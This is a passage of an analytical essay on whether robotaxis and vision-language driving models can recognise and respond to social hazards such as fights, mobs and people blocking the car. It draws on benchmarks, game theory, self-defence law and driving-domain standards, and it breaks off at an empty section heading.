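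*AnchorReasoning* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a larger project, found a similar gap between naming things and understanding their behaviour. The team labelled 416,119 frames from WOD-E2E, Waymo's dataset of unusual driving. In each frame they marked up to five road users, signs or obstacles that should affect the driving, and noted what each road user was doing and would probably do next. After training on these labels, eight models, including two versions of Alpamayo, named the type of thing correctly 90 to 98 per cent of the time, but got its likely next move right only 42 to 58 per cent of the time. The models worked from single frames, which must explain part of the gap.

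### Telling danger from oddity

A cautious driverless car could slow down for anything strange, and VLMs can be good at spotting strange scenes. In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025), Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues tested 33 models on photographs of ordinary objects in abnormal arrangements, such as traffic lights carried on a lorry or police cars crossing the road diagonally. When the prompt simply asked whether the scene was anomalous, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 85 per cent of the images correctly and GPT-5 83 per cent. But Gemini missed 30 per cent of the anomalous scenes, and GPT-5 missed 23 per cent.

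The researchers' own method, SAVANT, makes a model describe the road, the signs and signals, the movable objects and the surroundings separately before it decides whether a scene is odd. With some prompt tuning, this helped an older Gemini model catch 90 per cent of the odd scenes, up from 62 per cent. The team then used the method to label thousands of images, corrected many of the labels by hand, and fine-tuned a small open model on the results. That model caught 91 per cent of the odd scenes and judged 94 per cent of all scenes correctly.

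Half of those test images showed odd scenes, though, which are rare on real streets. The published figures imply that the small model wrongly flags about 3 per cent of ordinary images. If it judged 50 ordinary images on every trip and its errors were independent, roughly three trips in four would include at least one false alarm.

*Hazard or Anomaly?* (2026), by Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues, examines whether AI models can distinguish danger from oddness. The researchers generated 610 images and labelled each one safe, odd but harmless, dangerous but ordinary-looking, or both odd and dangerous. They tested GPT-4.1, two Gemini Flash models and three models from the French company Mistral. Given only definitions and instructions, GPT-4.1 caught 95 per cent of the dangerous scenes, but 31 per cent of the scenes it called dangerous were not. Adding four worked examples cut that figure to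 20 per cent, but the share of dangerous scenes it caught also fell, to 90 per cent. Even the best combination of model and prompt got 23 per cent of the labels wrong.

The models often mistook unusual scenes for dangerous ones. In one photograph from another dataset, a model mistook ketchup on someone's clothes for blood. A model that reacts mainly to a bat on a street at night will also flag a boy carrying his bat home from practice.

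Dangers that have not developed yet are even harder to recognise. *BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on 500 labelled photographs of roads in Bangladesh. In 404 of the photographs the hazard was latent, such as a pedestrian half hidden behind a bus. The models were 88 to 89 per cent accurate at judging whether a hazard was present, but always answering "yes" would have scored 89 per cent. They were right about whether the hazard was latent or immediate in 1.6 to 12.4 per cent of the images, and one model, MiniCPM-V-4.6, never classified one as latent.

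InternVL3-8B missed all 58 of the most serious hazards, and the best of the three models caught only 13. Four undergraduates labelled the images, mostly relying on one person's first judgement for each, so some of the severity labels are debatable. But disputes over individual labels can't explain a score of zero out of 58. The models tended to give safe, vague advice, often to slow down and prepare to brake. That would do little harm on the night street and might be the right answer. The mistake over timing is more serious, because a latent danger calls for easing off, while an immediate one may call for hard braking with a lorry behind.

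Another set of models performed poorly on scenes involving emergency vehicles. In *SIREN-Bench*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 105 clips of emergency vehicles running red lights, squeezing between queues and driving on the shoulder, all seen from the emergency vehicle. Five open models had to classify each clip as normal, a near miss or a collision. Qwen3.5-9B was the most accurate, at 70 per cent, but the published figures imply that it labelled every clip normal. LLaVA-Llama3-8B labelled all but one of the clips a near miss. MiniCPM-V-4.5 labelled 48 clips as collisions, although only six were.

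The exact scores may not apply to robotaxis, because a robotaxi at a police line has a different view from an ambulance crew, and simulated traffic differs from real traffic. But a model that gives the same answer to nearly every clip is not interpreting the scene, and it can still score 70 per cent accuracy.

The car reversing on the street at night is a clue to a danger that the robotaxi may not be able to see yet. *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) collects 523 driving scenes that contain such a clue. For example, a car ahead might brake for an obstacle that isn't visible yet from behind. The danger itself came into view a median of 1.63 seconds after the clue.

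Seven small models scored between 0.22 and 0.36 out of 1 for working out the hidden danger, and between 0.27 and 0.45 after special training. Scores for their recommended actions rose much more, from between 0.27 and 0.60 to between 0.77 and 0.83. Another AI model did the marking, but the pattern is plausible. The models learned more about what a sensible response looks like than about how to identify the danger. This is still useful for a car, because slowing down is often right even when the car can't tell why another driver turned back.

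### Changing the path

Describing a scene correctly helps only if the car also acts on it. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether driving models respond to something directly in front of them. It inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into real driving recordings, at the point the recorded car would reach in half a second to two seconds. It changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow, so any change in the planned path had to come from the object.

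The researchers tested four VLAs (Alpamayo 1.5, Alpamayo 2, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive) and two models built on video generators instead of language models. Most barely reacted. Even when a pedestrian was two seconds ahead, the share of safe paths rose by about 2 percentage points or less for every model except the two Alpamayos. In more than a third of the trials with a crossing pedestrian, AutoVLA's path shifted by less than five centimetres on average. Alpamayo 1.5 did best, but 62 per cent of its paths were unsafe even in its most successful test.

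The two Alpamayo models reasoned much better than they drove. In the vast majority of trials with a pedestrian, the written reasoning included the pedestrian and a decision to slow or stop, but the planned path usually didn't slow the car enough to avoid a collision. Theodoridis and colleagues swapped the reasoning between the edited and the original scenes. The path was safer when the object appeared only in the scene than when the reasoning contained an instruction to yield to an object that wasn't there. When the object and the instruction were both present, the instruction helped somewhat, but both models still collided in most trials, even with an explicit order to stop immediately.

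This is the strongest evidence that a VLA that can describe a fight may not avoid it. The model could write that two groups of men appear to be about to fight and still drive past them at 40 kilometres an hour.

The objects inserted in the test were not fully realistic, and the researchers judged a single plan, whereas a real car makes a new one many times a second, so it may brake a moment later. The results also don't apply directly to robotaxis in service, which have other safety software. Waymo's low rate of pedestrian injuries would be impossible if its cars drove like AutoVLA did in this test.

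The way developers train these models may be partly at fault. Over its three stages of training, ReCogDrive's score on NAVSIM, the benchmark that rewards progress along a clear lane, rose from 84.1 to 90.8, but its response to a stationary car got worse. At low speeds, seeing the car at first increased the share of safe paths by 10.4 percentage points, but by the end of training it increased the share by only 3.3 points.

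The remedy took fairly little training. Reinforcement learning looked unpromising because it can only reinforce good paths that the model already tries. When ReCogDrive proposed 32 paths for each of 300 dangerous scenes, this method would have reinforced a safe path in only 1.3 per cent of the scenes. The researchers therefore calculated the paths they wanted, in which the car keeps to its route and brakes evenly to stop a metre short of the object if it can. They trained only the part of the model that produces the path, in 276 short steps.

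| ReCogDrive | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in safe paths from seeing the inserted object | 0.5 points | 41.4 points |
| The same with animals, which were not in the training | 0.1 points | 28.1 points |
| Safe paths behind a real, nearly stationary vehicle | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| Score on ordinary driving (NAVSIM) | 86.2 | 86.0 |

Theodoridis and colleagues argue that the endless variety of rare scenes calls for only a few responses, so developers could teach a model those responses directly and rely on it to recognise when they apply. The idea is also attractive for social hazards, because slowing down, stopping well short, turning round and pulling away would cover most of them.

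But this training can't simply be extended to the night street. To stop the model from braking at every inserted figure, the researchers also showed it people and cars beside its path and trained it to carry on as the human driver had. That was right for avoiding collisions, but a car that has to avoid a fight must respond to some people beside the road and not to others. Someone would first have to decide which roadside groups are dangerous, which is the same labelling problem that hampers ordinary driving data.

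Linking the reasoning to particular things in the image also improves the planned path. When Bao and colleagues trained Alpamayo 1.5 to point to each important road user before reasoning about it, its score under Waymo's human-rated scheme rose from 6.66 to 7.81 out of 10. Similar training without the pointing raised it only to 7.10. Pointing makes it harder for a model to produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with the street in front of it. However, the annotators gave priority to traffic signals, nearby or moving road users, and anything likely to enter the car's space, so they might not have marked men standing on the pavement.

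### How long an answer takes

The robotaxi on the night street has about 0.8 seconds to decide whether to stop well short of the men, who are 60 metres away. If it starts slowing as soon as something looks odd, it has about 4.4 seconds.

| Model and task | Time per answer | Distance covered at 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Small model fine-tuned by Brusnicki and colleagues to flag odd scenes | 0.08 s | 1 m |
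| Gemini 2.0 Flash, same question | 2.6 s | 29 m |
| GPT-5, same question | 28.7 s | 319 m |
| Models answering questions about road videos for Parikh and colleagues | 1–25 s | 11–278 m |
| Models trained by Bao and colleagues to reason and plan a path | 4.5–7.0 s | 50–78 m |

The car would be more than 250 metres past the men by the time GPT-5's answer arrived. The response times for models that run in a company's data centre probably include internet delays, and none of these researchers was trying to build the fastest possible system.

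Much of the delay comes from generating text. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The fine-tuned model that answers in 0.08 seconds produces two tokens. The models that Bao and colleagues trained produce about 350 to 400 tokens per frame, which works out at 12 to 17 milliseconds each. At that rate, a five-token warning would add less than a tenth of a second to the image-processing time. Nvidia's own 2025 paper on the first Alpamayo reports a response time of 99 milliseconds in a test car, whereas the same model took 7 seconds when it wrote out the longer reasoning.

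So these models aren't too slow to use, but the time available limits what they can do. A quick model could check the night street many times before the car has to commit to a course. A model that writes a paragraph first would miss even the 4.4-second limit. The two could work together, with the quick model slowing the car and the slower one deciding whether to turn round. The slower model would be more useful on a long, straight street, where a crowd 150 metres away leaves more than 13 seconds, though the crowd may have moved by the time the model answers.

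### Few fights in the tests

None of these tests measures whether a model in a moving car can recognise a mob, a street fight or a man waving a weapon.

| Test | Ability measured | Models tested | Mobs, fights or weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parikh and colleagues | Describing | 18, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | Not scored separately |
| Weng and colleagues | Describing | GPT-4o, Qwen-VL Max | Hostile driving only |
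| Brusnicki and colleagues | Judging oddness | 33, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | No category for them |
| Indukuri and colleagues | Judging danger and oddness | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash, three Mistral models | Weapons in the source material, but not a driving test |
| Al Maruf and colleagues | Judging danger, advising | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B, MiniCPM-V-4.6 | Roadside crowds, as a traffic hazard |
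| Zhu and colleagues | Judging danger | Five open models, including Qwen3.5-9B | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Judging danger, advising | Seven small Qwen and InternVL models | No category for them |
| Theodoridis and colleagues | Changing the path | Alpamayo 1.5 and 2, and four others | None |
| Bao and colleagues | Describing, changing the path | Eight, including Alpamayo-R1 and 1.5 | No category for them |

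Several of these models are also out of date. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and OpenAI, Google and others have released much stronger models since, so its failure on the road-rage videos is poor evidence of what a current model would do. The best current models can very likely describe a clear picture of a brawl. The results for small models are still more relevant, because a car's own computer can't run the largest ones.

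Newer models do not always drive more safely, either. On recordings similar to their training data, with a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead, Alpamayo 1.5 increased its share of safe paths by 35.7 percentage points and Alpamayo 2 by only 15.9. Both recognised the pedestrian about equally often, but Alpamayo 2 braked less.

A proper test for social hazards would use video from a moving car and pair each scene that turned violent with a similar one that didn't. It would score the path the model plans as well as its description of the scene. A model could do well on photographs of brawls and still fail this test, for instance because it couldn't make out a bat at 60 metres in the dark.

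### Whom a model finds threatening

A model that learns about danger from the web can also learn people's biases about who is dangerous. The people who wrote the captions and crime reports it learns from could have had the same biases as the participants who mistook tools for guns after seeing a Black face.

Hundt and colleagues (2025) found prejudice of this kind in language models that developers have proposed for controlling robots. Models labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as European or able-bodied. The researchers gave the models written descriptions, so the result doesn't prove that a car would misjudge a man on camera. But a VLM contains a language model, and the same associations could easily affect its judgement once it has identified what is in the image.

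None of the nine tests in the table was designed to compare how models judge people of different races, in different clothes or in different neighbourhoods. Al Maruf and colleagues do examine what they call Western-road bias, but this is a tendency to assume zebra crossings, pavements and lane markings that aren't there. It is unknown how biased driving models are by race, dress or neighbourhood.

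Even a modest bias would add up across a fleet. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless group in 1,000 as a threat, but two in 1,000 when the group is made up of young Black men. On a route that passes 50 such groups, almost 10 per cent of trips would have a false alarm instead of about 5 per cent. Even if the car only slows down, people on the pavement may notice that cars keep braking for them. If it turns round or doesn't pull over, residents, possibly including the men it wrongly flagged, will wait longer, walk further to be picked up, or fail to get a ride.

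The error could also reinforce itself. A company that treated its cars' alarms as a record of dangerous streets would send fewer cars to those streets, and so would have fewer uneventful trips to show that the alarms were wrong. Some taxi drivers have long refused passengers on similar grounds, but other drivers could still stop for them. Cars running the same software would all refuse.

A biased detector would also miss real threats. If it relies partly on hoods or skin colour, it will be slower to react to well-dressed men who are about to attack someone.

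Companies could test for this with the technique Theodoridis and colleagues used. They could insert the same figure into the same street, in the same pose and holding the same object, and change only the skin colour or the clothes. If the warning or the path changes, appearance must be the reason. Companies would need to check both the warning and the path, because a model can learn to write neutral descriptions while the car still keeps its distance.

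## Why does the car stay put when people threaten it?

A robotaxi may not leave even when the company knows that its passengers are under attack, as Waymo knew on Doug Fulop's ride. The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car Is A Reminder* explains that developers program most automated vehicles to stop when somebody comes close. Stopping is nearly always right, since most people who come close are crossing the road, getting in or walking past, but it also lets an attacker keep the car in place.

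### The blocking game

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others will do, offers a simple account of the problem. Let *g* be what someone gains by blocking the car, such as a few seconds saved, a laugh, or the pleasure of frightening the passengers. Let *H* be the harm he would suffer if the car did not yield, and *p* the chance that it doesn't. Blocking costs him *pH* on average, so he blocks whenever:

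*g* > *pH*

A hypothetical prankster values blocking a car at $20 and considers a serious injury as bad as losing $200,000. He blocks the car if the chance of serious injury is below 1 in 10,000.

| What he is facing | *p* | *pH* | Does he block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human driver who may be drunk, distracted or angry | 1 in 1,000 | $200 | No |
| A car that almost always yields | 1 in 100,000 | $2 | Yes |
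| A car that always yields | 0 | $0 | Yes |

If *p* is zero, any gain is enough, however terrible the harm would have been.

A company could in theory deter the $20 prank by raising *p* a little above 1 in 10,000. But the car would then pose the same risk to people who aren't trying to block it, such as a man who has collapsed or a child picking up a ball. If a fleet met a million people a year who did not get out of the way, it would hit about 100 of them. It would still not deter someone who valued blocking the car at $2,000, because that would require *p* to exceed 1 in 100.

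The police can also penalise people who block the car. If they catch a blocker with probability *q* and the punishment costs him *F*, he blocks only when *g* > *pH* + *qF*. A $500 fine would deter the $20 prankster if he expected the police to catch him more than 4 per cent of the time, even if *p* were zero. Robotaxis film everyone around them, so that rate ought to be achievable if companies hand over the footage and the police use it. However, Waymo refused to give Sherman Watson the video of the attack on him.

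### What the blocker wants

In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of his journal article, Millard-Ball (2016) applied this reasoning to people crossing the road. Pedestrians with the right of way usually still wait for cars, because the driver may not be looking. A driverless car removes that doubt, so they can walk out in front of it as long as it has room to brake. Millard-Ball expected this to slow driverless cars in dense cities so much that people would walk or cycle for some trips instead. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him as writing that riding in one would be like driving down "a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children".

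The Drive's *pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* points out that Millard-Ball's argument depends on pedestrians knowing which cars are driverless. That was doubtful in 2016, but a Waymo is now easy to recognise by the sensors on its roof. Even so, pedestrians have not brought San Francisco's robotaxis to a halt. One reason may be that Millard-Ball was describing a city where most cars drive themselves. Today, somebody who steps out in front of a Waymo may meet a human driver in the next lane. Most people also gain very little from holding up a stranger's taxi.

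*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models the encounter as a game of chicken. A car and a pedestrian are heading for the same spot, and at each step both choose whether to go slowly or fast. Going slowly takes longer, but if neither gives way they collide. Each can signal only by moving. The best strategy for both is partly random. Each becomes more likely to give way as they get closer, but some chance of a collision always remains. If the car ruled out a collision, the pedestrian would have no reason to give way.

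Even a tiny chance that the car won't yield can deter a pedestrian. Suppose giving way would delay him by 10 seconds, and he would accept a delay of 10 million seconds, or about four months, to avoid being hit. In a simplified one-step version of the game, he has no reason to push ahead once the chance reaches one in a million, which is *g* / *H*.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested the model on a real vehicle. Each of 27 volunteers crossed its path 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, the volunteers had to take small steps, and an operator on board could cut the power. Whenever the vehicle and pedestrian were on course to meet, the vehicle chose full or half speed at random, with probabilities set by the model. The pedestrian went first in 57 per cent of these situations, and people became more likely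 to give way as the distance shrank, much as the model predicts.

However, the volunteers behaved as if a "crash" were only as bad as a three-second delay. They knew that the vehicle was unlikely to hurt them, and Soni and Fox suggest that they may have moved because having it so close was uncomfortable. If so, a car might persuade most people to move by coming near them, without any real threat of hitting them. The operator had to make three emergency stops, and the volunteers involved said they had been testing the operator on purpose. They would have been less aggressive if nobody had been there to stop the vehicle. Their behaviour matches what the blocking game predicts when *p* falls to zero.

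A car can also threaten to waste a bully's time. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019), people played an online driving game in which their car and a virtual driverless car met at a one-lane bridge. They played 20 rounds and earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took. In the control group, the driverless car always backed off if the human barged onto the bridge out of turn. In the other group it backed off too, but in the next round it drove onto the bridge first and blocked it for 18 seconds while sounding its horn.

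The researchers call this a Stackelberg punishment. The car assumes that the other player will respond in whatever way earns them the most, and it picks the plan that is best for itself among those that hold that player's earnings to a set limit, here 2 cents. All 16 people in the control group who barged in once did so again, compared with 17 of the 31 who had been punished for it. Some of the effect may have come from the horn, which the researchers did not test separately.

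| Model | What the blocker wants | Why he might give way |
|---|---|---|
| Millard-Ball | To cross the road sooner | The driver might not stop |
| Fox and colleagues | To get past the car sooner | There is a small chance of a collision |
| Cooper and colleagues | To finish his own drive sooner | The car will delay him next time |

All these models assume that the blocker is in a hurry, but Fulop's attacker wanted to hold the car there. He lost nothing from a longer stand-off and had no reason to expect to meet the same car again. He wouldn't have minded the car being close either, since he was trying to lift it. An angry or drunk man may not think about *H* at all. The models are therefore a reasonable guide to nuisances, and they support letting cars be a little more assertive in ordinary traffic, but they are a much weaker guide to attacks.

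The models fit crowds even less well. Rasouli and Tsotsos cite studies in which pedestrians crossing in groups paid less attention to traffic and stepped into shorter gaps. People at the front of a crowd may also be unable to move back.

### When may a human driver push through?

Courts generally treat driving a car at someone as deadly force, because it can easily kill. In New York, as in most of the United States, people may use deadly force in self-defence only to stop someone they reasonably believe is about to use it, or to stop a few very serious crimes. New York also requires people outside their homes to retreat first if they can do so in complete safety. For a driver, retreating usually means driving away, but people may be blocking the car.

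Self-defence covers force against the attackers. A driver who breaks a traffic law or endangers bystanders to escape needs a different defence, usually necessity, which excuses a lesser harm done to avoid a greater one. English courts have allowed a similar defence called duress of circumstances. In *R v Willer* (1986), a driver drove slowly along a pavement to escape a gang of youths who were threatening him. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for reckless driving because the trial court had refused to consider the threat. In *R v Conway* (1988), a man drove off recklessly because he thought that two men running towards his car were about to kill his passenger. The men were plain-clothes police officers, but the court quashed his conviction too, so the defence can cover a frightened driver who makes an honest and reasonable mistake.

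Driving through a hostile crowd can seriously injure someone and still not get the passengers to safety, as happened in New York on 29 September 2013. Alexian Lien was driving through Manhattan with his wife and two-year-old daughter when a large group of motorcyclists surrounded his Range Rover. One slowed down in front of him, and the two vehicles touched. Other riders stopped around the car, and some attacked it. Lien drove away, running over a motorcyclist named Edwin Mieses, who was left paralysed. The others chased the family until traffic stopped the car, then smashed a window, dragged Lien out and beat him. Prosecutors did not charge Lien, and several of the riders went to prison.

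Lien had far better reason than most drivers to think his family was in danger. He disabled a man while trying to escape, and still did not get away. A robotaxi with the same information might have been right to move, but moving might not have ended the attack.

Four American states have passed laws that give drivers who hit protesters more protection than ordinary law does. The *US Protest Law Tracker*, kept by ICNL, a non-profit group that opposes restrictions on protest, lists such bills in 20 states, including these four, and one in Congress.

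| State | Protects the driver from | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Florida (2021) | Civil liability | The injury arose from someone's conduct in furtherance of a riot |
| Iowa (2021) | Civil liability | The driver took due care, and the injured person was blocking traffic without a permit |
| Oklahoma (2021) | Civil and criminal liability | The driver was fleeing a riot, reasonably feared serious injury, took due care and did not mean to hurt anyone |
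| Louisiana (2024) | Civil liability | The driver was trying to escape an illegal roadblock and reasonably believed he was in immediate danger |

Kevin West, a Republican state representative in Oklahoma, defended his state's law as protection for "citizens who are just trying to get out of a bad situation", according to Land Line's *Oklahoma law penalizes highway protests*. But the law may encourage drivers to see danger where there is none. It relies on an existing definition of riot, although Talking Points Memo called the term "undefined". ICNL describes that definition as very broad, since three people who make any threat to use force can qualify.

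None of these laws gives drivers a general right to run people over. The Iowa Legislature's *Immunity from civil liability for certain vehicle operators* (2021) does not protect a driver who acted recklessly or wilfully. Dave Aronberg, a former state prosecutor in Florida, told PolitiFact in 2025 that a driver there who hits a peaceful protester holding a sign can still face criminal charges.

Oklahoma's law would apply poorly to a robotaxi. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *Oklahoma Statutes* (2021), fleeing must have seemed necessary to protect "the motor vehicle operator" from serious injury or death. A passenger in the back of a Waymo isn't operating it, and an empty Waymo has nobody inside to protect. The law also covers only injuries that the operator causes unintentionally. A driver who panics may meet that condition, but a company that decided months earlier to let its cars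 push through people, knowing the risk, would find it much harder to argue that the injuries were unintentional.

I think most people would see a moral difference there too.

In a 2018 joint consultation with its counterpart for England and Wales, the Scottish Law Commission observed that society accepts drivers acting in the heat of the moment. People worry more about programmers who weigh up the same choice in advance.

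### Cars driven into protests

Drivers who decide that a crowd is dangerous, or say that they did, sometimes drive into it. Ari Weil, then a researcher at the University of Chicago, counted 104 incidents of vehicles driving into protests in the United States between late May and early September 2020. He judged 43 of them to be malicious. In some of the others he could not establish the driver's motive, and some of those drivers may have been frightened.

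A man who drove a pickup truck through a Black Lives Matter protest in Tulsa that year said he had feared for his life. One protester fell from an overpass and was paralysed. According to Talking Points Memo, Oklahoma's legislators cited the driver as the kind of person their law should protect, although he never faced charges. In Charlottesville, Virginia, in 2017, James Fields drove into a crowd of counter-protesters, killing Heather Heyer and injuring dozens of others. His lawyers also argued that he had been afraid, but the jury convicted him of murder.

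Like a frightened driver, a robotaxi could mistake a harmless crowd for an attack and drive into it. Suppose, using invented figures, that crowds surround a fleet's cars 1,000 times and 50 of those crowds are attacking. If the software detects 90 per cent of the attacks and mistakes 5 per cent of the harmless crowds for attacks, it will correctly report 45 attacks and raise about 48 false alarms. If the cars pushed through whenever the software reported an attack, more than half of the crowds they drove into would be fans, marchers or people dancing in the road. Banging on the windows is better evidence of an attack than a bat seen from 60 metres, but happy crowds bang on cars too.

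### Edging through pedestrians

The two law commissions asked the public whether a driverless car should ever "edge through" pedestrians, which would put anyone who didn't move at some risk of injury. They worried that people would take advantage of a car that always stopped. They also noted that a human driver may reasonably edge through people crossing in front, but not through a group standing round a casualty in the road, and that software may fail to distinguish the two.

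Of the 125 who answered, around 60 were strongly against and around 30 were in favour, mostly with limits, according to the analysis published by the Scottish Law Commission. These people and organisations chose to respond, so their arguments are more useful than the numbers, which are not a reliable measure of public opinion.

The question shocked many opponents. Disability groups pointed out that a deaf or blind person might not notice the car, and that a wheelchair user might be unable to get out of the way in time. IAM RoadSmart, a British road-safety charity, objected in *Self driving cars, the law and the nitty-gritty* (2019) that the cars might fail to detect people in a crowd. Detection has since improved a great deal, but a person lying behind several others is still hard for any sensor to detect.

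Charles Fox, who helped develop the chicken model, gave the strongest support, arguing that a vehicle must be able to carry out a credible threat "in order to make any progress at all". Waymo's 15 million trips in 2025 show that this claim was too strong. Fox added that the threat could be some harm other than a collision, and other respondents suggested audible warnings or a spray of water. Wayve expected edging forward to be necessary in most city centres.

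The most useful replies drew finer distinctions. The Freight Transport Association would have let a car edge forward among people who were walking, since they could move past it, but not towards people who were standing still. Apollo Vehicle Safety, a consultancy, distinguished edging forward to encourage people to give way from deliberately touching someone with the car, which it thought unlikely ever to be acceptable. Under either test, a car could edge through people leaving a football match but could not force its way past a man who refused to move.

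Many respondents wanted the car to hand control to a person inside it, which a robotaxi can't do. Others proposed making it a crime to obstruct a driverless car and using the car's recordings as evidence. That would raise *q* in the blocking game without raising *p*. However, the walking charity Sustrans opposed any law that stopped people from crossing where they liked, and a broad offence could easily apply to protesters and slow walkers as well as attackers.

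### Ways out of the night street

The robotaxi on the night street still has options that don't involve touching anyone, but most are available only before the men reach it.

| Option | What it needs | When it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Turning off early | A side street or room to turn round | When the car is too close to slow down for the turn |
| Keeping a gap | Open road between the car and the men | When the men walk up or traffic fills the space |
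| Reversing | A clear road behind | When a vehicle or a person is behind the car |
| Sounding the horn | Nothing | It stays available, but may not work |
| Locking and waiting | Doors and windows that hold | When the glass breaks, a fire starts or someone has a gun |

Turning off early is the car's best option, but also the first one it loses. Suppose there is a side street 40 metres ahead, between the car and the men. Braking gently from 40 kilometres an hour to about 15 for the corner takes about 27 metres, which leaves about 13 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to decide. A U-turn needs more room and can go wrong, as it did in Austin when a Waymo stopped across the road in front of an ambulance.

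If the car misses the turning, it can still stop 20 metres short of the men and watch them. One of them might then run at it at 5 metres per second. If the car starts reversing a second later, and speeds up by 2 metres per second every second until it matches his speed, he gets no closer than about 9 metres. If it waits for three seconds, he reaches it. The gap therefore gives the car a little time to get away, but only if it is ready to reverse. A car that stopped 5 metres away would have almost no time.

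Reversing is risky because somebody may be walking behind the car or a vehicle may come round the corner. A robotaxi has sensors on every side, so it should be better at reversing safely than a frightened human looking over one shoulder. At a red light, with traffic close in front and behind, neither can drive away. Stopping far enough back to steer round the car in front would help, and it has no drawback in ordinary driving.

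The horn may alert bystanders or startle someone who is only fooling around. Cooper and colleagues found informally in their experiment that people did not understand why the car was retaliating unless it honked. But on the night street, a horn would also draw the attention of two groups of angry men who may not have noticed the robotaxi. Honking makes more sense once someone is already attacking the car.

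### Is it safest to lock the doors and wait?

The advantage of locking the doors and waiting is that the car doesn't have to judge who is dangerous. It can't mistake a celebration for an attack and run someone over, and a crowd has less reason to see a stationary car as a threat. Fulop and Anders Sorman-Nilsson both came out unhurt after five or six minutes. A commenter on The Autopian's article asked what would happen if a thief got into a robotaxi with a stolen phone. If passengers could order the car to push through people, anyone who could book a ride could use it as a weapon.

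But the passengers bear the whole risk of a policy they didn't choose and can't override. The glass may give way, as Watson's windscreen did. Locked doors offer little protection against bullets, and in a fire the passengers need to get out, possibly into the crowd that started it. The cases that ended well don't prove that waiting is safe, because there have been few of them and a small change in some could have been disastrous.

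The argument for waiting is much stronger when the car is empty. No company should risk crushing someone to save a robotaxi from being burned, however expensive it is. With passengers on board, it matters where the attacker is standing. An attacker in front of the car leaves it no safe way forward, but one beside the rear door may leave the road ahead clear. Even if the car pulled away slowly, it could run over his foot or drag him if he were holding the handle. A taxi driver would probably accept that risk, and the passengers would be grateful.

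Waiting therefore seems the right default once people are touching the car, as long as there are exceptions. One reasonable exception would let a car with passengers pull away slowly, without driving at anyone, if someone has broken a window and the road is clear in one direction. Broken glass is far easier to detect than hostile intent, and celebrating crowds rarely break the windows of an occupied taxi. This exception might have spared Watson several minutes of the attack, depending on where the two men stood, but it would not have helped Fulop, whose windows did not break.

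## Do the limits on where and when the car may drive cover crowds and violence?

A company could avoid many of these dilemmas by keeping its cars away from trouble. Every robotaxi has stated limits on where and when it may drive, which make up its operational design domain (ODD). The standard definition of an ODD, from SAE's J3016, is the operating conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function".

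### What the lists contain

Engineers write an ODD by going through a list of conditions and stating which ones the car can handle. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) provides such a list, numbered PAS 1883 and written for BSI, Britain's national standards body. It has three groups: scenery, meaning roads, junctions and other things that don't move; environmental conditions, such as weather and light; and "dynamic elements", meaning traffic and the car itself.

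The weather entries, which include one for volcanic ash, are very precise. Rain is light below 2.5 millimetres an hour and a cloudburst above 100. Developers have to give wind speed both as an average over several minutes and as a three-second gust.

There is no entry for crowds, public events, disorder or crime. The closest entries are two under traffic, "density of agents" and "presence of special vehicles (e.g. ambulances or police vehicles)". Agents here include pedestrians, so a developer could use the density entry to keep a car out of packed streets and the special vehicles entry to keep it away from police operations.

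Density is a poor guide to danger, though. Suppose a company barred its cars from any street with more than one person per two square metres. On a stretch of road 10 metres wide and 20 metres long, 400 cheerful football fans would be at four times the limit, while ten men about to fight would be at a tenth of it. Doug Fulop's attacker was alone. A density limit might still have kept a robotaxi out of the Chinatown crowd in 2024, if the car had measured the crowd before being surrounded.

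Khastgir's document includes the ODD of a real trial held off public roads in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The ODD allowed wind of up to 15 metres per second, rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour, and light or moderate snow. It also allowed pedestrians, animals and anything else without a motor, with no limit on their number or what they were doing. West Ham United play in the park's stadium, so tens of thousands of football fans walk through the park on match days. The ODD doesn't mention match days, though the organisers may have dealt with them in some other way.

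BSI withdrew that edition in March 2025 (BSI, *Operational design domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, 2020). By then, its content had been used in an international standard, ISO 34503, and BSI (2025) describes the new PAS 1883 as guidance on applying that standard. ISO 34503 keeps the same three groups (ISO, *Road Vehicles*, 2023). Shakeri (2024), of the German Aerospace Center, shows its dynamic elements divided into two branches, "traffic agents" and the car itself. No heading in the standard mentions crowds, events, disorder or crime either.

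The omission is partly due to ISO's distinction between an ODD and a test scenario. An ODD describes the conditions around the car, while a test scenario adds what people do in those conditions. The presence of pedestrians on a street is therefore part of the ODD, but a fight between them is part of a test scenario. Developers should test how the car responds to badly behaved people, but passing such a test doesn't create a rule that keeps the car away from them.

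Developers and their customers can add their own entries to an ODD. Khastgir gives the example of a city council that writes an ODD into its contract for a driverless service. A council could therefore demand an entry for public disorder, but someone would have to define that term.

### Measuring a crowd's mood

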